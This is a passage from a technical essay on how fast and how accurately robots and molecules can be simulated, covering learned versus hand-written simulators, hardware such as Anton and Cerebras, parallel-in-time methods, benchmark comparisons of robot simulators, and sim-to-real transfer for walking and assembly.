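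Michael Janner and colleagues combined two other remedies in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019). They kept the predicted runs short, between 1 and 25 steps, and started each from a state the agent had visited in the environment, so the predictions could not drift far from real states. They also trained several networks and picked one at random for each prediction, because a mistake in one is less likely to appear in the others. On a simulated four-legged robot, their agent did as well after 300,000 steps in the environment as a good conventional method did after 3 million.

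Their agent also kept collecting new transitions from the environment, and the networks trained on those too. This corrects mistakes in the learned simulator that an agent has begun to exploit, but on a real robot it brings back the slow trials that the simulator was supposed to avoid. A tenfold saving is very useful, but much smaller than the thousandfold gains of a simulator that needs no correction.

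### Measuring the scene and writing the physics by hand

Some roboticists would rather use real measurements to improve an ordinary simulator. Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (November 2026), has "a high degree of confidence" that this approach will win. In what he calls "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real", researchers measure a real scene, rebuild it in a hand-written simulator, train a policy there, and put the policy on a real robot.

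Vedder argues from the history of language models, which first learned by imitating text. This made them fluent but often confidently wrong. Reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding then made them more reliable, because bad guesses earned low scores. Robots are still mostly at the imitation stage. When a policy fails, people show it what it should have done and add the correction to its training data. Vedder thinks people can't keep doing this for every new task, so robots will need reinforcement learning too.

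That argument explains why robots need a simulator, but the reason to prefer a hand-written one is that learned simulators fail in the ways described above. Reinforcement learning tends to find a simulator's mistakes, and a physics engine that checks for contact won't usually let a gripper lift fruit it hasn't touched. Hand-written simulators also have exploitable bugs, but a programmer can find and correct the faulty line, as Gigaflow's developers did with the tiny gaps in their roads.

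Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, gives the basic method for fitting such a simulator to reality. The developer records a real robot's states x and commands u, then looks for the physical properties e, such as friction and mass, that make the simulator's predictions closest to the recording:

e* = the e that minimises Σ |xₜ₊₁(real) − f_sim(xₜ(real), uₜ, e)|²

A learned simulator is trained to reduce the same kind of error. The developer adjusts only a few properties and leaves the laws of physics fixed, whereas a network has to learn everything from its examples. The hand-written simulator therefore needs much less data, but no choice of e will help if its equations leave out something important, such as how a cable stretches.

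The best published results for this approach come from World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026). The company records a real task, including the robot, its sensors and the objects, and rebuilds it as an interactive simulation. It checks the copy by running the same sequence of actions in simulation and in reality and comparing how the objects move. Then it produces thousands of versions that vary the lighting, clutter, friction and starting positions, and trains a policy in them.

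Policies trained this way, with no real-world training data, worked on several kinds of robot. Five of them each ran for an hour without human help, on tasks such as plugging in cables, moving test tubes and picking single pencils out of a pile. This is impressive because cables and dense clutter are hard to simulate. World Labs also uses the simulations to choose which policies are worth testing on hardware. But it gives no simulation speeds, so the results are better evidence that the method is accurate than that it speeds up simulation.

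They don't settle the argument about hand-written physics either. World Labs describes its system as a generative world model that combines different techniques for different tasks, so part of the simulation is learned. Its newer model, Atlas, can rebuild a real scene in 3D from one to several dozen images.

matwilso, in *learned sims*, an earlier essay, puts the case for going all the way. It compares hand-written simulators to computer vision before deep learning, when programmers tried to write rules for recognising objects and could not keep up with the variety of real images. Robots that work in many different homes will need simulators with just as much variety, and matwilso expects that only learning from data can provide it.

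Developers can already combine the two. The Stanford notes describe residual models, in which hand-written equations handle ordinary falling and sliding, and a network learns only the part of the real motion that the equations get wrong, such as the stretch of the cable. For Vedder's approach to work at scale, though, someone must find the properties of each new object with little effort. Photographs can supply an object's shape, but a robot usually has to lift or push it to learn its weight or friction.

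## How fast one simulated world can run

Hand-written and learned simulators both advance in steps, and each step starts from the result of the one before. A program can't work out where a falling cup will be at step 501 until it knows the cup's position and speed at step 500. The speed of one copy therefore has a ceiling, however many others run beside it:

highest single-copy speed = longest usable time step ÷ shortest computing time per step

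A robot simulator that advances 0.01 seconds per step and takes 10 microseconds to compute each step runs at 1,000 times real time. A program that follows individual atoms might advance only 2 femtoseconds per step (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). Even if it computes each step in 1 microsecond, ten times faster than the robot simulator, it runs 500 million times slower than real time, because each step covers five trillion times less simulated time.

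### How long a step can be

A simulator has to take several steps within the fastest motion it follows. In a molecule, that is usually the vibration of a hydrogen atom, which takes about 10 femtoseconds per cycle. *Ultra-fast Vapor Generation by a Graphene Nano-ratchet* (2017) tried several step lengths in a simulation of water vapour and porous graphene. The results barely changed below 1 femtosecond, so the researchers used 1-femtosecond steps. A program that treats some bonds as rigid doesn't have to follow their vibrations, so it can take slightly longer steps. *The Dynamics of a Highly Curved Membrane Revealed by All-atom Molecular Dynamics* (2022) used steps of 2.5 femtoseconds.

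For robots and games, the fastest events are usually collisions. In *Speeding up simulation* (alvaro_unity903, 2021), a thread on the forum of the game engine Unity, a developer wanted an agent to observe its world every 0.2 seconds, but found that physics steps of that length ruined the collision calculations. A ball moving at 5 metres a second travels a metre in 0.2 seconds, far enough to pass through a wall between steps. A Unity employee suggested keeping the physics steps at 0.02 seconds and letting the agent decide on every tenth one, which reduces the agent's computing but not the number of physics steps.

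Programs that simulate air or water divide space into cells, and many of them update each cell using only its immediate neighbours. An influence can then spread by only one cell per step. If a real wave would travel further than that, the program computes the new state without the information that determines it, and the errors usually grow until the results are meaningless. The Courant condition expresses this limit:

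speed of the fastest wave × time step ÷ cell width ≤ C

C depends on the method and is often about 1. Sound travels through air at about 340 metres a second, so if C is 1, a program that follows sound waves through cells 1 millimetre wide can't take steps longer than about 2.9 microseconds. To keep up with real time, the computer would have to finish each step within that time.

Implicit methods avoid this limit by solving for all the cells together, so a change in one cell can affect the whole grid in one step. Each step takes more computing, and the simulation blurs any motion that happens faster than one step. This works well if nobody needs to follow the sound waves.

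### How quickly a computer can finish a step

In each step, the computer does arithmetic, fetches numbers from memory and, if several chips share the work, sends data between them.

A single simulated robot needs only one chip. *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) timed a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid on an ordinary processor. One copy ran 1,957 control steps a second, each covering 0.02 seconds, which is 39 times real time. Each control step contains four physics steps of 5 milliseconds, so a physics step took about 0.13 milliseconds to compute. The G1 in *BiGym 2.0* needs about the same computing time per physics step but runs several times slower, mostly because each step covers only 1 millisecond. The two tests also used different computers and tasks.

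The same robot ran at only 12 times real time when it was the only copy on a consumer GPU. With 8,192 copies on that GPU, each ran at 1.8 times real time. Compared with the single copy on the ordinary processor, the full GPU produced about 370 times as much experience, but each copy ran 22 times slower.

GPUs are slow at single short steps partly because each calculation has to be launched separately. *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (Doijade, Alekseenko et al., 2025) describes this problem in GROMACS, a widely used program for simulating molecules. At its fastest, GROMACS computes a step in 100 to 200 microseconds on several GPUs. Each step involves about 20 launches, which typically take 2 to 10 microseconds each, so launches could take up the entire step if the program didn't overlap them with other work.

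The GPUs also have to exchange data, because each one handles the atoms in its own region of space and at every step needs the positions of atoms just outside it. GROMACS sends these positions in three directions, one after another. Doijade and colleagues let the GPUs send the data themselves instead of waiting for the main processor, which made simulations running across several machines up to twice as fast.

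### Machines built for one long run

D. E. Shaw Research designed computers, called Anton, only for simulating molecules. Their chips have circuits that directly compute the force between two atoms, and a network that carries atom positions with very little delay. Shaw and Moraes (2021) report in *Anton 3* that the third generation was over 100 times faster than any other supercomputer then available. According to PSC's *National Anton Resource for Biomolecular Simulation*, a 64-node Anton 3 in Pittsburgh was due to open to academic researchers in April 2025.

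A chip from Cerebras reaches similar step rates with programmable processors. Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips, but Cerebras makes one chip from each wafer, 21.5 centimetres across, with 850,000 cores. Each core has its own memory, which is as fast as the core, and a message reaches the neighbouring core in one clock cycle. Perez, Thompson and colleagues used the chip to simulate 200,000 atoms of the metal tantalum, with four cores per atom, and reached 1.144 million steps a second (*Breaking the mold*, 2024).

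The Anton and Cerebras step rates in the table come from a list of speed records that Perez and colleagues compiled. The speeds are based on assumed time steps of 2 femtoseconds for GROMACS, 2.5 for all three Antons and 1 for Cerebras.

| Simulated world and machine | Computing time per physics step | Speed of one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot, ordinary processor | 128 µs | 39 times faster than real time |
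| Humanoid robot, one of 8,192 copies on a GPU | 2,800 µs | 1.8 times faster |
| Molecules, GROMACS on several GPUs | 100 µs | 50 billion times slower |
| 24,000 atoms, Anton 1 (2007) | 11.4 µs | 4.6 billion times slower |
| 24,000 atoms, Anton 2 (2014) | 2.5 µs | 990 million times slower |
| 24,000 atoms, Anton 3 (2021) | 1.0 µs | 410 million times slower |
| 200,000 atoms, Cerebras (2024) | 0.87 µs | 870 million times slower |

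At Anton 3's speed, simulating a millisecond takes nearly five days, and simulating a second would take about 13 years. Some proteins fold within a millisecond, so the machine is useful to biologists. But an atomic simulation of a chemical reaction lasting several minutes would take thousands of years, too long for an agent to learn from.

Communication seems to have limited the speed of the later Antons more than arithmetic did. According to *The Specialized High-Performance Network on Anton 3* (2022), computing power rose 24-fold from Anton 2 to Anton 3, but the bandwidth between chips rose only 2.1-fold. The record step rate rose 2.4-fold, though this understates Anton 3's improvement because it set its record with 64 chips, while Anton 2 used 512.

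Progress on ordinary hardware has been slower still. Perez and colleagues found that the record step rate rose about tenfold per decade from 1970 to 2005, along with processor clock speeds. Clock speeds then levelled off because of the heat from faster chips, and manufacturers added more processors instead. Since 2010, records on this hardware have stayed between about 10,000 and 100,000 steps a second.

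Better software can still help programs that are far from those records. *Scaling Molecular Dynamics with ab initio Accuracy to 149 Nanoseconds per Day* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how to speed up a program in which a neural network computes the forces between atoms almost as accurately as quantum mechanics would. On 12,000 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, the program went from 4.7 to 149 simulated nanoseconds a day, which is still 580 billion times slower than real time.

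### What more processors can do

Dividing one simulated world among more processors speeds up only the part of each step that they can share. Amdahl's law gives the result when a fraction s of the work can't be shared and N processors divide the rest:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

If 5% of a program's work can't be split among processors, 64 processors make the program about 15 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster.

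*Train for Accuracy, Execute at Scale* (2026) reports a simulation of about a million atoms with a measured speed-up of about 29 on 64 GPUs compared with one, or 45.8% of the ideal. By Amdahl's law, this corresponds to s ≈ 1.9%. Another 64 GPUs would raise the speed-up only to about 38, and no number of GPUs would raise it above about 53. These estimates are probably optimistic, because s here includes communication, which tends to grow as GPUs are added. With 11 million atoms, 64 GPUs achieved 73.9% of the ideal speed-up, since each GPU had more to compute between messages.

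Extra processors are therefore better at making a simulated world bigger than at making it faster. *Isothermal-Isobaric Molecular Dynamics with a Foundation Interatomic Potential in LAMMPS* (2026) found that adding chips to one machine allowed a larger salt crystal, up to 47,000 atoms on eight GPUs, but did not reduce the time needed to compute each step. According to Perez and colleagues, the supercomputer Frontier can process about 25 trillion atom-steps a second, which is 25 steps a second for a trillion atoms. *Wisevolve Potential Engine* (2026) reports 142 million atom-steps a second on one GPU, but the simulation had 15.1 million atoms and so advanced only about nine steps a second.

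Even on the Cerebras chip, with its very fast communication, adding cores soon stops making the simulation faster. With one core per atom, the tantalum simulation ran 700,000 steps a second. Four cores per atom made it 1.6 times as fast, but six were slightly slower than four.

For air and water, more detail slows the simulated world down even if processors are free. Suppose an engineer halves the width of the cells in a three-dimensional simulation. There are now 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as many cells, and the Courant condition halves the time step, so the program needs twice as many steps:

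8 × 2 = 16 times the work

If the cells are half as wide, eight times as many processors could at best handle the extra cells without making each step take longer to compute. But the program still has to compute twice as many steps one after another, so the simulated world runs at half its former speed. With cells a tenth as wide, the work grows 10,000-fold. Extra processors can offset at most a factor of 1,000, so the simulation runs ten times slower.

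Real programs don't benefit from even that much. *The Role of Interfacial Tension in Direct Numerical Simulations of Drop-Film Interaction* (2026) tested a program that simulates drops hitting a film of liquid, on a grid of 512 × 512 × 512 cells. The program sped up well on up to four chips, but adding chips beyond 16 hardly made it faster. A step took 1 second on 64 chips, while a single chip simulating only a 64th of the cells took 0.25 seconds. The researchers attributed most of the loss to causes such as communication delays and uneven division of the work.

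### Computing later steps before earlier ones are finished

If more processors can't compute each step much faster, they could work on different stretches of simulated time at once. In the Parareal method, a fast, inaccurate simulation first runs through the whole period and gives a rough state for the start of each stretch. The processors then simulate all the stretches accurately in parallel. The end of one stretch won't quite match the start of the next, so the program corrects the starting states and reruns the stretches until they match. If 100 stretches match after five rounds, the simulation runs at most 20 times as fast.

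Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, explain when a related method works. Their program guesses the state s at every step, then measures how badly each guess fits the one before:

mismatch at step t = sₜ − f(sₜ₋₁)

Here f is the rule that advances the simulation by one step. The correct run is the only one in which every mismatch is zero. In each round, the program approximates f with a linear rule near the current guesses and uses it to correct all the states together. Linear steps are easy to combine in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, and so on, so a million steps need only about 20 levels.

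Gonzalez and colleagues prove that for a predictable system the whole computation takes time at most proportional to (log T)², where T is the number of steps. For a million steps, (log₂ T)² is about 400. The actual saving is smaller than this suggests, because each level takes longer than an ordinary step, and the method needs a very large number of processors.

"Predictable" here means that small disturbances die out. In a chaotic system they grow roughly as e^(λt), where t is time and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. *Prob-GParareal* (2025) gives 1/λ as 1.1 time units for the Lorenz system, a three-variable model inspired by the weather. At that rate, a small error grows about 22,000-fold in 11 units.

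Chaos therefore ruins the early guesses, because a tiny error near the start makes everything later wrong. Each step may still follow almost perfectly from the one before, so the mismatches between steps are a poor measure of how far off the guesses are. *Towards Scalable Parallel-in-Time Turbulent Flow Simulations* (2012) found that the later stretches settle only after the earlier ones, which brings back the wait the method was supposed to remove. Finer detail often makes this worse, because the smallest eddies change fastest and tend to have the largest λ. In experiments with neural networks, *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) found that the number of rounds rose sharply just where the system became chaotic.

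Chaos doesn't make a speed-up impossible, though. *Multigrid Reduction in Time for Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2022) reports what was, to its authors' knowledge, the first speed-up for a chaotic problem. The problem was the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable flame fronts, among other things. The theorems on fast-forwarding allow for such cases.

For training agents, the method may suit a robot that walks steadily and recovers from small pushes better than one that is still learning and falls over in a different way each time. The rounds of correction also add to the total computation, so a developer who needs many short attempts would do better to use the processors to run more copies of the simulation.

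### Computing slow forces less often and skipping the waiting

A simulation can also save time by computing only the fast-changing forces at every step. Forces between distant atoms change slowly, so Anton recomputes the long-range electric forces only every few steps. Suppose these forces take half the computing time and the program updates them every third step. The average step then takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67 of its former time, so the simulation runs 1.5 times as fast. Updating them even less often could at most double the original speed, because the other half of the work remains. It would also risk errors, because the delayed forces act like regular pushes and can build up a vibration, as well-timed pushes do on a swing.

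Much larger speedups are possible when the events of interest are rare. An atom in a crystal may vibrate in place billions of times before it hops to an empty site. Enhanced sampling methods make such hops more frequent, for instance by raising the temperature or adding an artificial force that pushes the atom out of place. A researcher can correct for the change when calculating averages, such as how often the atom is in each site. But Perez and colleagues point out that these methods distort the order and timing of events. That would be a serious problem for an agent that has to learn when to act.

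Parallel-replica dynamics, one of the methods that *Score dynamics* (2023) reviews, keeps the timing right and is a rare case in which running extra copies makes one history pass faster. It starts many copies of the crystal from the same arrangement and runs them until an atom hops in any of them. If the chance of a hop is the same at every moment, the first hop among a thousand copies comes about a thousand times sooner than it would in one copy. The program adds up the time simulated in all the copies, counts the total as the time before the hop, and restarts every copy from the new arrangement.

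The method stops helping when hops come too quickly for the copies to become independent of one another. Perez and colleagues say that slow, continuous change without clear waiting periods is extremely hard to speed up, even with advanced methods. An agent that adjusts a furnace every few moments would also keep interrupting the wait between hops.

Researchers can also lengthen the time step by replacing groups of atoms with heavier, slower beads, or by training a neural network to take long steps, but then they no longer follow every atom.

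### How far machines are from the physical limits

The Cerebras chip takes 743 clock cycles to compute one step for 200,000 atoms. Even if it needed only one cycle, about 1.2 nanoseconds, the simulated atoms would still move more than a million times slower than real ones.

Much faster switches are possible in principle. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system to change into a clearly different state:

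minimum time = h ÷ 4E

Here h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. For one electronvolt, a typical energy for chemistry, the minimum switching time is about 1 femtosecond. Much higher energies would allow faster switching but would break the chip's chemical bonds. If a simulation step needs at least 100 such switches in a row, a step that covers 1 femtosecond would take at least 100 femtoseconds to compute, so the simulated atoms would move at least 100 times slower than real ones. The Cerebras chip is nearly nine million times slower than that limit, which leaves a lot of room for improvement, but no ordinary chip is likely to simulate atoms step by step in real time.

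Heat becomes a constraint well before this limit does. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Cerebras chip draws 23 kilowatts, so each core uses about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per clock cycle, enough to erase 11 billion bits at that minimum. A core handles far fewer bits per cycle, so physics would allow much cooler chips, which could run faster.

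The limits leave far more room to speed up robot simulations than molecular ones, because each step covers much more simulated time. Each physics step for the humanoid in *LocoMuJoCo* takes 128 microseconds to compute, or roughly half a million clock cycles on a modern processor. Hardware built for a single robot could probably cut this time greatly, as Anton did for molecules. If it computed each 5-millisecond step in 1 microsecond, about as fast as Anton 3 computes a step for 24,000 atoms, the simulation would run at 5,000 times real time.

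## What speed costs in accuracy

A programmer can speed up the simulation of a humanoid by using longer physics steps, or by stopping the calculation of the forces between foot and floor before it is finished. Either change makes the simulation less accurate. People disagree about whether today's fast simulators rely on such shortcuts so heavily that robots trained in them fail in the real world.

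For robots that walk or handle rigid objects, the errors in fast simulators mostly do little harm. In a side-by-side test of seven fast simulators, speed and accuracy were only loosely related, and a policy can learn to cope with moderate errors. The errors do more harm when a task depends on physical details that the simulator leaves out, such as how a cloth stretches.

### Where the errors come from

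A foot that lands on a floor goes from feeling no force to feeling a large one within milliseconds. Most robot simulators treat the foot and the floor as perfectly rigid and look for forces that stop them from overlapping. For friction they usually apply a simple rule:

sideways friction force ≤ μ × force pressing the surfaces together

Here μ is a single number for each pair of materials, but real friction also depends on dirt, wear and the fine texture of the surfaces. He and Xu (2026) point out in their survey of 232 works, *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, that the files describing a robot to a simulator don't record this texture.

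When several objects touch, each contact force affects the others, so the program adjusts the forces repeatedly until they are consistent. Developers can save time by running fewer rounds of adjustment, but blocks in a stack may then sink into each other or slide when they should stay put. With long time steps, a fast ball can pass through a wall, or the program can detect a collision late and push the objects apart too hard.

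Genesis AI also lists errors unrelated to contact, in lighting, camera properties and the timing of the robot's controller. A simulator can also give the policy information that real sensors can't, as Gigaflow did. Many real humanoids, for example, can't directly measure how fast their bodies are moving. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) set the policy's speed input to zero on the real robot, so the policy had to infer the robot's speed from recent observations.

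Reducing these errors doesn't have to make a simulator slower, because a better algorithm can improve speed without giving up accuracy. NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* says that most physics engines trade speed for realism, but presents the company's Newton engine as an exception. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise*, reports that Newton can simulate cables and cloth, and that policies for one robot-hand task trained up to 2.5 times as fast in it as in NVIDIA's previous set-up. Genesis AI's new contact method guarantees that objects never overlap, and runs up to 103 times faster than the standard method with the same guarantee. Both companies are describing their own products.

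### A steel ball and 27 wooden cubes

*GPUSimBench*, the source of the speed figure for the Genesis arms, also compares simulators with reality. Zhang and colleagues built a wooden ramp with a slope of 20 degrees and stacked 27 wooden cubes at the bottom, three by three by three, each 2 centimetres wide and weighing 5 grams. In each of 16 trials, they rolled a 178-gram steel ball into the stack and recorded where the cubes were after five seconds.

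They then built the same scene in seven simulators, using laboratory measurements of friction and bounciness, and ran 16 copies in each. This gave 16 × 27 = 432 simulated cube positions and 432 real ones. To compare the two sets, a program pairs each simulated cube with a real one in whichever way makes the total distance smallest. The error is the average distance within these pairs:

error = smallest possible value of (1 ÷ 432) × Σ |simulated position − paired real position|

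The table also shows how much the results varied when every copy and every run began identically. The last column comes from a separate speed test, in which each simulator ran as many copies as it could handle of the same kind of stack falling onto a floor.

| Simulator | Error against reality (cm) | Difference between copies (cm) | Difference between runs (cm) | Speed with falling cubes (steps a second) |
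|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill | 2.52 | 4.76 | 0 | 73,750 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 3.38 | 0 | 1.39 | 30 |
| MJX | 3.97 | 0 | 0 | 5,340 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 4.23 | 4.55 | 2.15 | 166,000 |
| Genesis | 4.78 | 0 | 0 | 22,340 |
| Isaac Lab | 5.40 | 4.21 | 0 | 471,890 |
| Madrona | 211.60 | 32.53 | 11.47 | 481,080 |

Six of the simulators put the cubes within one to three cube widths of where they really ended up. Madrona's cubes kept sliding because its solver produced too little friction, and its average error was more than three times the width of the board. This fault doesn't necessarily affect GPUDrive, which runs on Madrona but doesn't use this solver to move its cars.

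Faster simulators were not consistently less accurate. The two fastest were also the two least accurate, but Isaac Lab was almost as fast as Madrona with a fortieth of the error, and ManiSkill was more accurate than three slower simulators. Among the six that worked properly, speed varied about 16,000-fold and error only about twofold. ManiSkill and Isaac Lab use the same physics engine, PhysX, so how developers set up an engine probably matters as much as which engine they choose.

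The accuracy test covers a single scene, on one consumer GPU, with particular versions of each program. It includes no soft objects, liquids or cameras, and the measured friction values are approximate. Even a perfect simulator would score above zero, because two sets of 16 real trials would also differ. The test doesn't involve a robot, so it can't show whether a policy trained in ManiSkill would do better in reality than one trained in Isaac Lab.

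### Why identical starts can end differently

Zhang and colleagues switched off all deliberate randomness, but in ManiSkill the cubes in one copy still ended up an average of 4.76 centimetres from those in another. The differences begin with rounding. A computer stores each number with limited precision, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. In the 32-bit format that GPUs commonly use, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the 1 is lost when the first sum is rounded. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1.

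A GPU splits a calculation among thousands of threads, which may add their results in a different order each time, so the totals can differ very slightly between runs. These differences can change which way a cube balanced on its edge falls, and therefore which neighbours it hits. They can also change which contacts the solver handles first, or when the forces agree closely enough for it to stop.

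Genesis and MJX gave the same result in every copy and every run. This helps researchers compare two training methods, because the simulator adds no differences of its own. It doesn't make the simulation more realistic, because real trials vary too. The variation in ManiSkill's results may even have improved its score, since 16 different outcomes can resemble 16 real trials better than one outcome repeated 16 times. Such variation is mostly harmless in training, and developers usually add much more on purpose.

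### The dispute over Genesis

Stone Tao, first author of the ManiSkill3 paper, argued in a blog post that Genesis's claimed speed of 430,000 times real time came from a very simple scene. With a camera switched on, Tao wrote, Genesis ran at only about ten times real time.

In one section of a benchmark report, Genesis's developers respond to the charge that their simulator was 150 times slower than claimed. The report confirms that the speed announced at launch was measured with a robot arm in a "static setting", meaning it was holding still. The report also includes harder scenes. According to Simulately's summary page, *Genesis*, the simulator was up to 8.8 times faster than ManiSkill when a gripper had to hold an object and follow a simple path.

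Speed tests by Zhang and colleagues, who built neither program, help explain why the two sides disagreed so widely. Genesis computed 11 million steps a second with a moving arm, 75 times as many as ManiSkill. With 27 falling cubes, it computed 22,340, and ManiSkill was more than three times faster. Genesis was therefore about 500 times slower with the cubes than with the arm, running at 223 times real time summed over 2,048 copies. Tao was right that the launch figure is a poor guide to speed on tasks with many objects, but Genesis is very fast at simulating arms.

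Rendering camera images slows every simulator. *Demonstrating GPU Parallelized Robot Simulation and Rendering for Generalizable Embodied AI* (Tao, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) gives ManiSkill's top speed with images as just over 30,000 frames a second, less than a thousandth of the 43 million that Genesis advertised without images. Speeds with images are hard to compare because simulators render them differently. ManiSkill's *Performance Benchmarking* notes that its comparison with Isaac Lab isn't like for like, since Isaac Lab traces light rays and ManiSkill used a simpler method.

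*Why A New Physics Simulator*, part of Genesis' official documentation, still says that Genesis is 10 to 80 times faster than its rivals "without any compromise on simulation accuracy and fidelity". In the cube test, it came fifth out of seven for accuracy, close to most of the others. That result is respectable, but it doesn't support such a sweeping claim.

### How much of the cost of detail is waste

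BEHAVIOR is a set of more than a thousand simulated household tasks, such as cleaning a bedroom, in detailed rooms with realistic images. RLinf, a project that develops software for training robots, cut the time for each step, including running the policy, from 1,028.7 milliseconds to 41.2, according to its paper *Accelerating the “ImageNet Moment” of Embodied AI* (2026). This reduces the time for 2,048 steps from 35 minutes to 84 seconds.

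Almost none of the 25-fold gain came from simplifying the physics:

| Change | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Stop drawing windows and image types that the policy never uses | 4.8× |
| Draw images only when the policy is about to look at them | 3.3× |
| Run the policy and the simulator at the same time | 1.6× |

The second change works because the policy outputs a sequence of actions at once, such as 32. The original program drew a full set of images after every action, although the policy used only the last set. The new program still computes the physics and rewards at every step, but skips the unused images. Each copy also needs 2.1 processor cores instead of 10, so more copies fit on one machine.

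Much of the time BEHAVIOR seemed to spend on realism therefore went to work that no policy needed, and removing that work did not reduce accuracy. The detailed household simulation is still tens of thousands of times slower than the Genesis arm simulation, which renders no images, has no furniture for the arms to collide with and runs no policy.

### Training a policy to tolerate a wrong simulator

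There are two main ways to deal with the errors that remain. System identification is the usual name for the method in the Stanford notes, which fits friction, mass and similar properties to recordings of the real robot. Domain randomisation, which Dactyl's developers used, trains the policy in many altered versions of the simulator, so a rough range for each property is enough. Instead of maximising the reward in one simulated world, the algorithm maximises

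average over e of (expected reward in a simulator with properties e)

where the program draws e at random from the ranges that the developer has chosen.

*MorFiC* (2026), a study of four-legged robots, gives typical settings. The friction coefficient varies from 0.5 to 1.25, the robot gets a push of up to 1 metre a second every 15 seconds, and its commands arrive up to six time steps late. Training on 4,096 copies takes about two hours on a laptop GPU.

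This protects a robot only against errors that the developer thought to vary. In *HuMBLE* (2026), humanoids that moved well in simulation often stumbled in reality because they kept their ankles too stiff. The simulated floor was perfectly flat, so the foot always landed at the expected angle and the robots never learned to let the ankle give. The developers added rough ground to the training to correct this.

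Randomisation can also make a policy too cautious, which He and Xu call conservatism. A robot that has to stay upright on ice as well as concrete may learn to take short, careful steps on both. He and Xu note that this caution is worthwhile when failure is expensive and the real conditions are unknown, but otherwise lowers performance. *HuMBLE* introduced rough ground only halfway through training, in case it spoiled the style of the robot's movements.

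One way to reduce this loss of performance is to let the policy identify its current conditions. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot whose policy estimates properties of its surroundings from its recent movements and adapts within a fraction of a second. The robot can then move carefully on ice without also being slow on concrete.

System identification avoids the extra caution, but someone may have to repeat the measurements as parts wear out. It also cannot make up for a wrong equation, as with the stretching cable. On one four-legged robot, the largest errors came from a formula for how its motors respond to commands. Researchers replaced the formula with a small neural network trained on data from the real motors, and the resulting policies worked on the robot without further training.

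Most successful projects combine the two methods. He and Xu recount a 2018 experiment in which randomisation alone did not get a four-legged robot to walk in reality. The team had to improve the motor model before randomising what was still uncertain. Zhang and colleagues similarly advise developers to randomise around an accurate simulator rather than use randomisation to make up for a consistently wrong one. Varying the friction a little around Madrona's faulty value, for instance, would probably not have stopped the cubes from sliding away.

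### Walking transfers easily

Walking suits this approach well. If a foot lands a centimetre from its target, the robot can usually correct the error with its next step. Real floors also vary in friction, so a good walking policy has to tolerate such differences anyway.

Today's fast simulators are accurate enough for training humanoids to walk and run. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained humanoids to walk in a quarter of an hour on one consumer GPU, with random pushes, rough ground and varied physics. The policies then ran on two real robots, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. *Push the Limit* (2026) describes a full-sized humanoid that learned to sprint and take sharp corners in simulation. Its policies ran on the real robot with no further training, although its developers randomised only the usual properties, such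 as friction, mass and motor response.

### Assembly depends on what the robot can feel

Fitting a peg into a hole leaves much less room for error. In the tightest tests by Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *InsertAnything*, the gap between peg and hole was 0.02 millimetres, thinner than a human hair. No robot simulator predicts contact forces that precisely. Yet policies trained only in simulation succeeded in most attempts on a real arm, provided they could feel the forces at its fingertips:

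| Shape of peg | Successes with force sensing | Successes without |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Hexagon | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Triangle | 17 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| L-shape | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Force sensing lets the policy correct its mistakes during the task. If the peg presses against one side of the hole, the policy detects the push and moves the other way, so it doesn't need an exact prediction of the force. Ma and colleagues encouraged this by multiplying the simulated forces by a random factor in each episode, so that the policy could rely on a force's direction but not its size. In some episodes the policy got no force readings. They also randomised friction, the stiffness of the arm's controller and the apparent position of the hole.

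One policy trained only on a hexagonal peg succeeded in 152 of 160 real-world attempts across eight new tasks, including plugging in USB connectors, fitting power plugs and meshing gears. Its job was narrower than a factory worker's because the peg was already in the gripper at the start of each attempt, and a person had shown the robot where the hole was by guiding the arm there by hand.

Results are worse when the robot also has to find, pick up and turn the part. In *Play2Perfect* (2026), a robot hand that did all of this succeeded in 10 out of 10 real attempts with a 10-millimetre gap, 9 with a 2-millimetre gap and 6 with a half-millimetre gap. Most failures came in the last moments of contact, when the hand could block the camera's view of the part and the simulated forces were least reliable.

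In *AlphaNIST*, Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on 20 assembly tasks with parts as small as 4 millimetres. It learned without demonstrations and discovered techniques such as putting a peg down and picking it up again nearer the end. It succeeded 98.2% of the time in simulation, but the half-millimetre result in *Play2Perfect* is a reason not to expect the same success rate from a real robot.

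### When simulated scores mislead

A policy can score well in simulation and still fail often in reality. *SimRetract* (2026) trained a robot to take over a retractor, the tool that holds a wound open, from a surgeon. One version of the policy received an extra image marking the tool's pixels. Without that image, the grasping success rate fell from 94% to 88% in simulation, but from 90% to 22% in reality. A developer who looked only at the simulated scores might have left the image out to save computing time.

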